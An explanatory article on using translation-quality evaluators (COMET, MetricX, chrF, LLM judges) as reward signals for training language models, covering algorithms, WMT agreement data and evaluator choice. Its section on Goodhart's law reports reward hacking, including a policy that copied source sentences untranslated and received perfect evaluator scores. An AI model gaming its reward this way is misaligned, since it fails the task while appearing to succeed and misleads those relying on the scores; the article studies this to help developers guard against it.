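# Translation evaluators as reward signals in the post-training of language models

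## What it means to train a translator on an evaluator's score

A translation evaluator is a program that gives a translation a numerical score for quality. Researchers built the first ones to compare translation systems because human assessment is slow and expensive. Developers can also use the score to train a language model. The model produces translations, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring translations more likely. Developers do this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of general text, and call a score used this way a reward.

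Hugging Face's *Metric Card for COMET*, a documentation page for one widely used evaluator, gives scores for several candidate translations of the German sentence "Dem Feuer konnte Einhalt geboten werden", which means roughly that somebody managed to halt a fire. The trusted translation is "They were able to control the fire". "The fire could be stopped" scores 0.19, "The girl went for a walk" scores 0.00, and a word-for-word copy of the trusted translation scores 1.0.

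These scores correctly rank the accurate sentence above the nonsense, but 0.19 looks low for a rendering that is arguably closer to the German than the trusted translation is. The wording of the trusted translation probably explains much of this, because COMET takes it as an input alongside the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect on 6,902 test items in 14 translation directions. Replacing the source sentence with a wrong one lowered COMET's average score by about 0.04, while replacing the trusted translation with a wrong one lowered it at least eight times as much in every direction. This distortion is often tolerable when comparing two systems over thousands of sentences, since it affects both. The developers also warn on Unbabel's *COMET* page that raw scores from models older than 2022 can't be interpreted directly and are useful mainly for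 ranking.

In training, an algorithm uses the same scores to update the model, without a person to discount a misleading one. Suppose a model produces all three English sentences for the German one, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The average of 0.19, 0.00 and 1.0 is about 0.40. "The fire could be stopped" scores below that, so the update makes a correct translation less likely, along with the nonsense.

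### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most translation models first go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example translations. For a source text $x$ and a human translation $y$, SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In SFT, the model learns to give a high probability to each next word of the human translation, given the source and the words before it. For the German sentence, the only target is "They were able to control the fire". *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes several drawbacks. SFT tends to ignore equally valid alternatives, and mistakes in the human translations directly affect the updates. Training also doesn't match use, because the model continues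 the human translation during training but afterwards has to continue its own output, which may already contain an error.

Reinforcement learning drops the fixed target. The model, now called the policy, generates a translation $\hat{y}$ of its own, and the evaluator returns a reward $R(\hat{y})$. Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(\hat{y})\right]$$

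REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for this, samples a translation and adjusts the parameters to increase $R(\hat{y}) \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$. This is the SFT formula, except that the text comes from the model and its log-probability is multiplied by a weight from the evaluator. A larger reward raises the translation's probability more, and a negative reward lowers it. Later algorithms such as GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same source, differ largely in how they calculate the weight and how much they let one update change the model.

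The policy can therefore learn from translations that no human wrote, but only from those it generates itself. If it never generates a decent translation, there is no good output to reinforce, which is one reason developers usually run SFT first.

The best-known version of this idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, credit Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work with making it the dominant way of aligning language models. In the usual pipeline, people compare pairs of outputs from an SFT model for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model $r$ to those choices, commonly so that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B equals $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, they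 train the policy on the reward model's scores, because people could not judge every output that training generates. They usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model.

### Why translation borrows its reward models

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. Translation has no such check because, as *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) notes, the set of correct answers for each input is large and usually unknown. An exact-match test would reject "The fire could be stopped" if the reference translation were worded differently, even if both were correct.

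Translation has a large stock of human ratings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition and has people rate the entries. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), WMT annotators began in 2017 to score each segment (usually a sentence) from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. WMT has since moved to protocols in which annotators mark errors, but direct assessments remain the most plentiful training data. For *COMET-poly* (2025), Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues had about 600,000 such segments to train on, from competitions up to 2023.

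Learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are neural networks fitted to ratings of this kind, so they already do the job of the reward model that RLHF trains in its second stage. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) argue that most tasks require a reward model trained from scratch, while translation can use an existing metric.

Unlike the reward model in RLHF, which is trained on outputs of the model it will help train, a borrowed metric was trained on translations from other systems, often older ones. Unbabel's default COMET model, for instance, was trained on assessments of WMT entries from 2017 to 2020. This is a drawback because, as Züfle and colleagues note, metrics tend to perform worse on translations unlike their training data, and reinforcement learning can move a policy towards such translations.

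The ratings also vary in quality. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-assess top entries from WMT's 2020 competition, which crowd workers and a mix of researchers and translators had originally rated. The two sets of ratings ranked the systems quite differently, and for Chinese to English they were negatively correlated. A metric trained mostly on the more plentiful WMT ratings will tend to reproduce their errors.

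### References, quality estimation and MQM

The trusted translation in the opening example is called a reference. Lexical metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters a candidate shares with the reference. Many learned metrics take the source, the candidate and the reference as input. Quality estimation (QE) scores the candidate against the source, without a reference.

QE is attractive for training because it works on any text in the source language, including text that nobody has translated. But a reference carries a good deal of information. Züfle and colleagues trained a baseline COMET model with and without references and tested both versions on the 2024 competition. The models' scores for individual segments correlated weakly with human scores, at 0.245 with a reference and 0.105 without. References also have a drawback in reinforcement learning, because a bad reference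 produces a bad reward.

To find out whether any of these evaluators is right, researchers compare them with human judgement, and the most trusted form of it is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators mark each error in a segment and give it a category and a severity. Freitag and colleagues proposed these weights:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark up (non-translation) | 25 |
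| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and a major error adds 5 points, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). An invented candidate translation of the German sentence reads: "On Monday the fire could be brought to a stop ." Monday isn't in the source, so adding it is a major error. One annotator also marks "could be brought to a stop" as awkward (1 point) and the stray space before the full stop (0.1), for a score of 6.1. A second annotator marks only the major error, for a score of 5. The segment's final score is their average, 5.55.

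The weights are a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The scale also varies between projects. Züfle and colleagues convert MQM marks with the formula 1 − (5 × major errors + minor errors)/100. On that scale, the first annotator's marks come to 0.93, which looks like an excellent score even though the sentence contains an invented fact.

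Professionals also disagree with each other about translation quality. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. Agreement is significantly lower with simpler rating methods, but even these figures mean there is a lot of noise in the human ratings that researchers use to test evaluators.

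### From BLEU to quality estimation

Reinforcement learning for translation is older than RLHF for chatbots. Around 2016, researchers began training neural translation models directly on evaluation metrics, mostly BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a candidate shares with the reference. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) cite earlier findings that gains in BLEU did not bring real gains in quality. One reason they give is that when a phrase does not match the reference, BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless synonym from a mistake that reverses the meaning. Two candidates that differ only in such phrases get the same score, so comparing them provides no training signal.

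Shu and colleagues tried BLEURT as the reward instead. For each source sentence their model produced ten candidates, and the update widened the gap in probability between the candidate with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. They trained on four language pairs, all into English:

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
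| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores in all four language pairs but lowered BLEU in three, by eight points for Japanese. Because the two scores conflicted on whether the translations had improved, Shu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the outputs for German, Russian and Japanese. The BLEURT-trained models won on coverage (keeping all of the source's meaning) in 23% of comparisons and lost in 17%. On adequacy (getting the meaning right) they won 24% and lost 22%, and on fluency the split was even.

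Shu and colleagues conclude that coverage and adequacy tend to improve, but the evidence is thin. They had at most 150 comparisons, so the lead on coverage amounts to about nine sentences, and the workers judged against the reference and did not have to consult the source. For Japanese, the untrained model won slightly more often on adequacy. It is safer to conclude that the policy did not start producing gibberish, and that a large fall in BLEU need not mean a comparable fall in quality.

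Two years later Ramos and colleagues compared BLEU, COMET and a QE version of COMET as rewards. Training on either form of COMET gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU itself. Since those rewards did not include BLEU, the higher BLEU scores are better evidence of improvement than higher COMET scores would be. The QE reward did about as well as the one with references. The best results depended on first filtering the training data for quality, and without that step, reinforcement learning sometimes brought no significant gain.

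Researchers have since applied QE rewards to languages with little translated text. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained two small translation models on source sentences alone, with a reward that averaged a QE metric and a measure of similarity in meaning between source and translation. Scores on chrF++, a lexical metric that was not part of the reward, rose in all 13 languages. They also had one annotator in each of four languages compare about 50 pairs of old and new translations without knowing which was which. For Traditional Chinese, which had gained 3.94 chrF++ points, the annotator preferred the new translation in 68% of cases and the old one in 8%. For Turkish, Polish and Bengali, the preferences were indistinguishable from chance, even though Bengali had gained almost two points.

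Lexical metrics are still used as rewards. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), on legal translation, used chrF directly as the reward for translation quality because chrF values already lie between 0 and 1.

### Goodhart's law, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To apply this to an evaluator, let the reward be $R(y) = Q(y) + E(y)$, where $Q$ is the true quality of a translation and $E$ is the evaluator's error. Over a large set of ordinary translations, much of the error may average out, and $R$ ranks systems reasonably well. But training can increase $R$ by raising either $Q$ or $E$. While the policy still makes plain mistakes, fixing them raises $Q$. As those run out, more of any further gain has to come from $E$. This requires no intent to cheat, because the algorithm makes any high-scoring output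 more probable, whatever the reason for its score.

An example on Unbabel's page shows what $E$ can look like. The Portuguese source asks whether something can be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes. The candidate translation reads "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?", which turns a deadline into a duration. xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, scores it 0.96 and marks one minor error. A policy would lose almost no reward for habitually making this mistake.

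Training a translator on an evaluator's score can lead to over-optimisation or reward hacking. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after true quality has started to fall, while the reward still rises. It can come from many small biases that nobody could name individually. In reward hacking, the policy exploits a specific flaw in the evaluator to gain reward without doing the task better. This can happen in one language while average quality across the others is still improving. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found an example when they trained on QE rewards: in certain language directions the model copied the source sentence instead of translating it, and the evaluator gave the copy a perfect score.

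## Choosing an evaluator to serve as the reward

The available evaluators range from simple text-comparison formulas to large language models with a grading prompt. They differ in whether they need a reference translation, what human data was used to build them, which mistakes lower the score and how much compute each score takes. Compute per score matters more in training than in testing, because a run of 1,000 updates, each using 64 source texts with eight candidate translations per text, needs 512,000 scores.

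### Lexical and similarity metrics

BLEU counts the word sequences a candidate shares with the reference and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. chrF compares characters, so the right word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. Neither uses human ratings, and both run on an ordinary processor. Both penalise candidates that lack the reference's words, whether the candidate omits content or paraphrases it well.

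YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare vectors from a pre-trained neural network, so a synonym can count as a near match. They need a reference translation but no human ratings.

All these metrics depend on the reference being good. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared language pairs where human judges had ranked the reference alone in first place with pairs where they had ranked it around the middle of the competing systems. Agreement with people about which systems were better was lower in the second group, by 0.152 for chrF and 0.043 for COMET on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer's references come from web pages or older translation software, chrF is likely to reward translations that reproduce their faults.

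### Regression metrics

A regression metric is a learned metric that outputs only a quality score. COMET-22, the version of COMET that most researchers use as a baseline, is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network. COMET-22 converts the source, the candidate and the reference into vectors and computes a score from them.

CometKiwi needs no reference translation. It processes the source and the candidate together, so it can relate words in one to words in the other. The 2022 version was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger successor was trained on more than 940,000 rated examples in 38 language pairs.

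Google's MetricX predicts an MQM score from 0 to 25. Google trains it first on direct assessments, standardised to remove differences in scale, and then on a mixture of MQM scores and direct assessments converted to the 0–25 range. MetricX-24 accepts a source, a candidate and a reference, and works as a QE metric if the reference is empty. Lower scores are better, so a training pipeline has to reverse the score, for example by subtracting it from 5.

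Regression metrics need one pass through the network per candidate and generate no text, so they are fast for their size. Their sizes vary a lot, however, as COMET-22 has roughly half a billion parameters, while MetricX-25 builds on a model with 12 billion. These metrics can recognise a valid paraphrase and many mistranslations, but a developer cannot tell from the single score which error lowered it.

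### Evaluators that mark errors

xCOMET marks errors by labelling the words that belong to them, along with a severity. It comes in sizes of 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters and accepts the source, the reference or both. Because it labels existing words and writes nothing, it still needs only one pass.

GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM use a language model to list the errors in a translation. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 with three worked examples, the same ones for every language pair, to give the category and severity of each error without a reference translation. A program then adds up the MQM weights. AutoMQM began as a similar prompting method. For the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the Google Translate Research Team fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to list errors, using WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023. Generating a list takes much more computation than producing one number,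 but it lets training penalise the faulty words instead of the whole sentence.

That benefit depends on accurate marks. Lavie and colleagues found that evaluators in 2025 still struggled to locate errors and judge their severity, with large differences between languages. Under the usual MQM weights, an evaluator that finds an invented date but calls it minor deducts 1 point instead of the 5 a professional would deduct.

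### Reward models trained on preferences

Developers can also fit a reward model to choices between two translations. WMT's ratings supply such choices at no extra cost, since two translations of the same source with human scores of 85 and 60 make one preference. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which is the name for the RLHF preference formula $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. With $y^+$ as the better translation and $y^-$ as the worse one, developers minimise the negative logarithm of that probability:

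$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

If the model scores the preferred translation 2 points higher, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a 2-point lead for the other translation gives a loss of 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every translation of one source would not change it. Scores for different sources therefore need not be comparable, and a rule such as "discard everything below 3" may be stricter for some sources than for others. This matters little in GRPO, which compares candidates for the same source.

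The formula also ignores how much better the preferred translation was, so 85 against 60 counts the same as 85 against 84. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) keeps that information by training a metric that takes a source and two candidates and predicts which is better and by how much. A term in its training pushes the prediction to change sign when the candidates swap places. *PEAR* reports better results on WMT's 2024 data than closely matched QE metrics that score one candidate at a time. Using such a metric as a reward takes more computation, because comparing every pair among eight candidates means 28 predictions, while a regression metric needs eight scores.

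### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no rated translations. The developer writes a prompt with a scale, supplies the source and the candidate, and reads a score from the answer. The prompt can include requirements that a trained metric has no input for, such as a formal tone or a list of approved terms. A judge can also rank all the candidates for a source in one call.

These judges are usually the most expensive option. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, tried to make one as cheap as possible. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for only a score per segment, without a list of errors or a justification, and sent up to 20 segments at a time. Scoring the test set of WMT's 2026 competition still took 68.2 million tokens (word fragments) of input and 10.7 million of output. At 500 input tokens per score, the 512,000 scores in the training run above would take 256 million input tokens, almost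 four times as many.

Smaller models with downloadable weights cost less and allow confidential text to stay in-house. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompt models of under 30 billion parameters to return a score, MQM errors, corrections and a full revised translation in one pass. They report highly competitive agreement with people when ranking whole systems, which is easier than the task an evaluator faces in training.

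### From WMT ratings to rewards and back

Most of the evaluators described so far draw on WMT in some way. For its 2026 score-prediction task, WMT offers participants nearly two decades of human judgements to train on (WMT, 2026): rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016, MQM from 2020, and error span annotation (ESA) for 2025. In ESA, annotators mark errors and then set a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

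Google turned the ratings into rewards when training TranslateGemma, its family of open translation models. It had already fitted MetricX-24 and its AutoMQM model to WMT ratings. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 128 translations of each selected source text and kept the ones that MetricX scored best. They fine-tuned TranslateGemma on these and other data, then applied reinforcement learning with MetricX, AutoMQM, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model as rewards. The synthetic translations served as the references that chrF needs, so even chrF, a simple formula, rewarded similarity to text that MetricX had helped select.

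On a 55-language extension of WMT's 2024 test set, TranslateGemma improved on the original Gemma 3's MetricX scores in every language pair, with English to German going from 1.63 to 1.19. Professional translators also marked errors in translations of WMT's 2025 texts in ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model clearly beat the original in seven of them. But its MQM score (lower is better) was 2.3 against the original's 2.2 in English to German, and 10.3 against 10.2 in Czech to German. Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names.

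The two tests used different texts, so the comparison for German is rough. Still, MetricX was used to select the training data, provide a reward and measure the result, and in at least one language the human ratings did not reflect the improvement in MetricX scores. COMET scores also improved, but COMET was trained on some of the same WMT ratings as MetricX and can make the same mistakes. Using the same or a related evaluator for training and testing is called metric interference.

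Tuning translation systems on a metric also affects WMT's own measurements. Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers had probably tuned on a metric, then recalculated how well evaluators rank the rest. Agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.681 to 0.747 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25, but barely changed for chrF and GPT-4.1. So COMET and MetricX are less reliable for the systems that use them as rewards.

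Metrics also influence which translations people rate. WMT's organisers used automatic scores to choose the systems for human evaluation in 2025, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that these scores may favour systems that generate many candidates and use a metric to pick one. Some systems that wrote in the wrong language or script were still selected. A good system that the metrics score too low may be left out, in which case there are no human ratings of it for training the next generation of metrics.

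The way references are made is also changing. The overview of the 2026 evaluation tasks (WMT, 2026) describes references that people made by editing machine translations, or that programs generated and selected. A metric that compares candidates with such references could favour translations that resemble the output of the systems used to make the references.

### How closely evaluators agree with people

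WMT tests whether an evaluator can identify the better of two translation systems after scoring many segments from each, which is called system-level agreement. It also tests whether the evaluator can identify the better of two translations of the same segment, which is called segment-level agreement.

The system-level task is easier because random errors mostly cancel when scores are averaged. If an evaluator's random error on one segment is typically 10 points, the error of an average over 1,000 segments is about 0.3 points. In reinforcement learning, each candidate's own score affects its update, so the scores for a given source are not averaged in this way. Random errors in these scores mostly slow training, since they partly cancel over many updates. A recurring error, such as a preference for longer sentences, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

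Judging a policy's candidate translations during training is probably harder for an evaluator than WMT's segment-level test. The candidates come from one model and are often nearly alike, while WMT compares output from about 20 different systems.

For system-level agreement, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, the organisers calculate a p-value from the human scores, $p_h$, and one from the evaluator's scores, $p_m$, to express how confidently each set of scores puts one system ahead. The result is the average of $1 - |p_h - p_m|$ over all pairs. For segment-level agreement in 2025, they took all pairs of translations of the same segment and counted how often the evaluator and the annotator agreed that one was better or that the two were equal. Here are some of the Lavie and colleagues results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references:

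| Evaluator | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25 without reference | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
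| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Control: translation only | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control: source only | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two controls help interpret the segment-level column. The source-only control gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only when the annotator also scored two translations equally. Its score therefore implies that about 19% of pairs are ties. An evaluator that ordered every pair at random would score about 0.40, and the best one in the table scores 0.558. GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi score slightly below the other control, which has no access to the source and so cannot check the meaning.

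Claude 4 ranks systems very well but does worse than random at ordering individual translations, probably because of tied scores. A judge that gives 85 to three different translations is marked wrong on every pair in which the annotator saw a difference. In training, tied candidates provide no signal about which one to prefer, so a coarse judge wastes samples, but the ties do not train the policy to prefer worse translations.

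The strong result for chrF surprised the organisers, who say they need further analysis to explain it. They point to difficult source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages than in earlier years. They also used chrF to pick the segments that systems had translated most differently and sent only those to the annotators, which may have favoured metrics like chrF.

WMT's 2026 results look quite different. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces official scores for the eight language pairs that the organisers had given priority:

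| Evaluator | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

LLM judges without references now lead at both levels. The segment-level numbers are not comparable with those of 2025, because WMT replaced the measure with a correlation between differences in score, which penalizes ties less. The judges are also newer models, and the scores alone don't show how much each change contributed to their lead. Llama, an older model, still does poorly as a judge. Among evaluators without a reference, Gemini 3.6 Flash outperforms CometKiwi by enough that CometKiwi is hard to recommend for these languages, except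 for its low cost.

The prompt seems to matter less than the model. Tencent's judge, TransRubric, checks each translation against a list of error types. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it scores 0.744 at the segment level, compared with 0.736 for the official entry that uses the same model.

Human annotators also find close comparisons difficult. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators and TransRubric (with two open-weight models as judges) scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the team used the averages as the standard. For pairs of translations of the same source, the annotators agreed with the standard on which was better 54.7% of the time on average, and TransRubric agreed 59.9% of the time. Three of the ten annotators agreed with the standard more often than TransRubric did. When TransRubric scored a translation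 ten times, its scores typically varied by about 3 points, while the ten annotators' scores varied by about 16. A reward with little random variation makes training steadier, but a judge that scores consistently can still be consistently wrong.

### Languages with little rated data

Trained metrics are weakest in languages that have few human ratings. Lavie and colleagues note that these metrics tend to give translations into such languages lower and more variable scores. A constant penalty for a language cancels out when training compares candidate translations of the same source, but extra variability does not.

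In 2025 some systems failed completely in this kind of language. They wrote standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal), or Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. The organisers tested whether evaluators could pick out translations that an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of bad translations found with the share of alarms that were correct:

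| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25 without reference | 77% | 45% | 51% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Control: source only | 76% | 18% | 8% |

In the Arabic column, a control with no access to the translation reaches 76% because so many of the translations were bad, so the evaluators' scores there are less impressive than they look. The scores are also inflated because the organisers used the human answers to choose each evaluator's cut-off. A simple program that checks the alphabet would handle the Serbian problem better than any of these evaluators.

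For some languages, nobody can test the evaluator properly. Garland and Berger had no rated translations into Northern Sámi, and neither of them speaks it. They took 2,000 segments and damaged half with random omissions, additions and punctuation errors. They acknowledge that the result is far from a real test set. Northern Sámi was one of the eight languages in the 2026 averages above, so readers can infer little from those averages about how any evaluator did on it.

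Sindhujan and colleagues tried to train a better evaluator for one such language, Malayalam, which is spoken in southern India. They collected 5,000 machine translations from English. Three annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100 and wrote a short remark about its errors. In one example, the source sentence says that passengers will pay more to travel in air-conditioned and first-class carriages. The translation leaves out the type of carriage, and one annotator wrote "Missed some parts".

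Their method, ALOPE-RL, trains the evaluator itself with GRPO. The policy is a small language model that writes a score, a list of error types and a description of the errors, and the reward measures how well these match the human annotations. For the descriptions, the team had the language model DeepSeek-V3 expand the annotators' remarks into reference texts. The reward has up to six components:

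| Component | How it works | Weight with all six | Weight in the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1 minus the distance from the human score, divided by 100 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Score band | 1 for the same one of six bands, with partial credit for near misses | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Error types | Types in both lists, divided by types in either list | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Description | Similarity to the reference description, by BERTScore | 0.20 | Not used |
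| Length | Full reward for descriptions of 60 to 140 words | 0.10 | Not used |
| Format | Full reward if every required field is present and filled | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Suppose the annotators' average is 62 and the model predicts 70. The exact-score component is 0.92, and the band component is 1, because both numbers fall between 51 and 70. If the model lists an omission and a fluency error where the annotators noted only the omission, the error-type component is 0.5. With correct formatting, the reward in the best setting is 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.851.

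The team trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of the translations, with four outputs per input and no KL penalty. Gemma 3 4B did best, with a rank correlation of 0.571 between its scores and the human scores on the remaining 1,000 translations, compared with 0.474 for CometKiwi and 0.352 for xCOMET-XL. Using all six reward components gave 0.543, and dropping the error types as well as the description and length gave 0.550. The researchers suggest that the description and length rewards added noise.

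However, the prompt that produced the 0.571 correlation includes the annotators' remarks on the translation being scored, such as "Missed some parts". These remarks give the model a large advantage over CometKiwi, which gets only the source and the translation. With the same remarks and no training, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.562, and the difference from 0.571 was not statistically significant. When the team trained and tested Gemma without remarks, the correlation fell to 0.241, below both CometKiwi and ordinary fine-tuning of the same model (0.277).

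The best version can't serve as the reward for a translation policy because it needs written remarks on each translation, and nobody will have written any for translations the policy has just produced. The remarks could still be useful for checking a small sample by hand. For Malayalam, the stronger choices without remarks are CometKiwi and DeepSeek-V3, which tie at 0.474, but neither matches human judgments closely enough to be used without supervision.

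### Matching an evaluator to the situation

WMT's rankings of evaluators are a starting point, but they are based on other systems' translations. A more relevant test uses translations from the model about to enter reinforcement learning. The developer samples several translations for each of a few hundred source texts, has translators rank them, and checks how often each evaluator's top choice for a source matches the translators'. The test also shows how often each evaluator gives tied scores. The recommendations below assume that a separate program checks the output language.

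| References | Language coverage | Compute budget | Evaluator to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good human references | Any | Ordinary processor | chrF | Penalises valid paraphrases |
| Good human references | Many WMT ratings | One GPU | COMET-22 or MetricX with reference, combined with chrF | COMET and MetricX share training data, so neither can check the other |
| None, or poor ones | Many WMT ratings | One or a few GPUs | MetricX without reference | Less reliable on systems tuned to metrics |
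| None, or poor ones | Many WMT ratings | Several GPUs, with a need to locate errors | A fine-tuned AutoMQM model | Wrong severity labels distort the reward |
| None, or poor ones | Many WMT ratings | Large budget for paid models | A recent LLM judge, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash | Tied scores, and cost that grows with every sample |
| None, and the text is confidential | Many WMT ratings | Several GPUs | An open model of under 30 billion parameters, prompted as in CompactQE | The evidence is mainly for ranking systems |
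| None | Few or no ratings | Any | The better of CometKiwi and an LLM judge on a locally rated sample | Weak agreement with people, so human checks must continue during training |

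## Turning scores into training updates

Suppose a policy produces four translations of one source text, and MetricX gives them error scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Subtracting each score from 25 gives rewards of 22, 23, 23 and 24. The training algorithm then uses these rewards to update the policy's parameters. Some algorithms use the scores only to choose which translations to learn from, while others also use the size of each score to set the size of the update.

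### Fine-tuning on the best sample

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest methods, reward-ranked fine-tuning. The policy generates K outputs for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. This is ordinary SFT, with the policy's own output in place of a human translation. In the example, the developer trains the policy on the translation with reward 24 and discards the other three. The improved policy then generates new outputs for the next round.

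Because sampling, scoring and training are separate steps, RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time. It also uses only the ranking of the rewards, so 22.9, 23.0, 23.0 and 23.1 would lead to the same choice as more widely spaced rewards in the same order. But RAFT learns nothing directly from bad outputs, so if a policy sometimes invents a date, no update specifically lowers the probability of doing so.

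Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours translations that the evaluator overrates. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the evaluator's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 8 will then score about 1.4 points too high on average, and the best of 32 about 2.1. Dong and colleagues suggest that ranking makes RAFT more robust to noisy rewards than PPO. This may hold for small random errors, but with more samples, the chosen translation is more likely to be one that scores highly because of a recurring flaw in the evaluator.

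In *Mending the Holes*, Liu and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with a baseline that used only one round of sampling and fine-tuning. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and fine-tuned the model on the translation with the highest reward for each.

### Learning from scored pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt. In the example, a developer could pair the translation that earned a reward of 24 ($y^+$) with the one that earned 22 ($y^-$).

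DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a KL penalty, here with weight $\beta$ and starting model $p_0$. (Papers usually call $p_0$ the reference model, but it has nothing to do with reference translations.) The best possible policy for this goal is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

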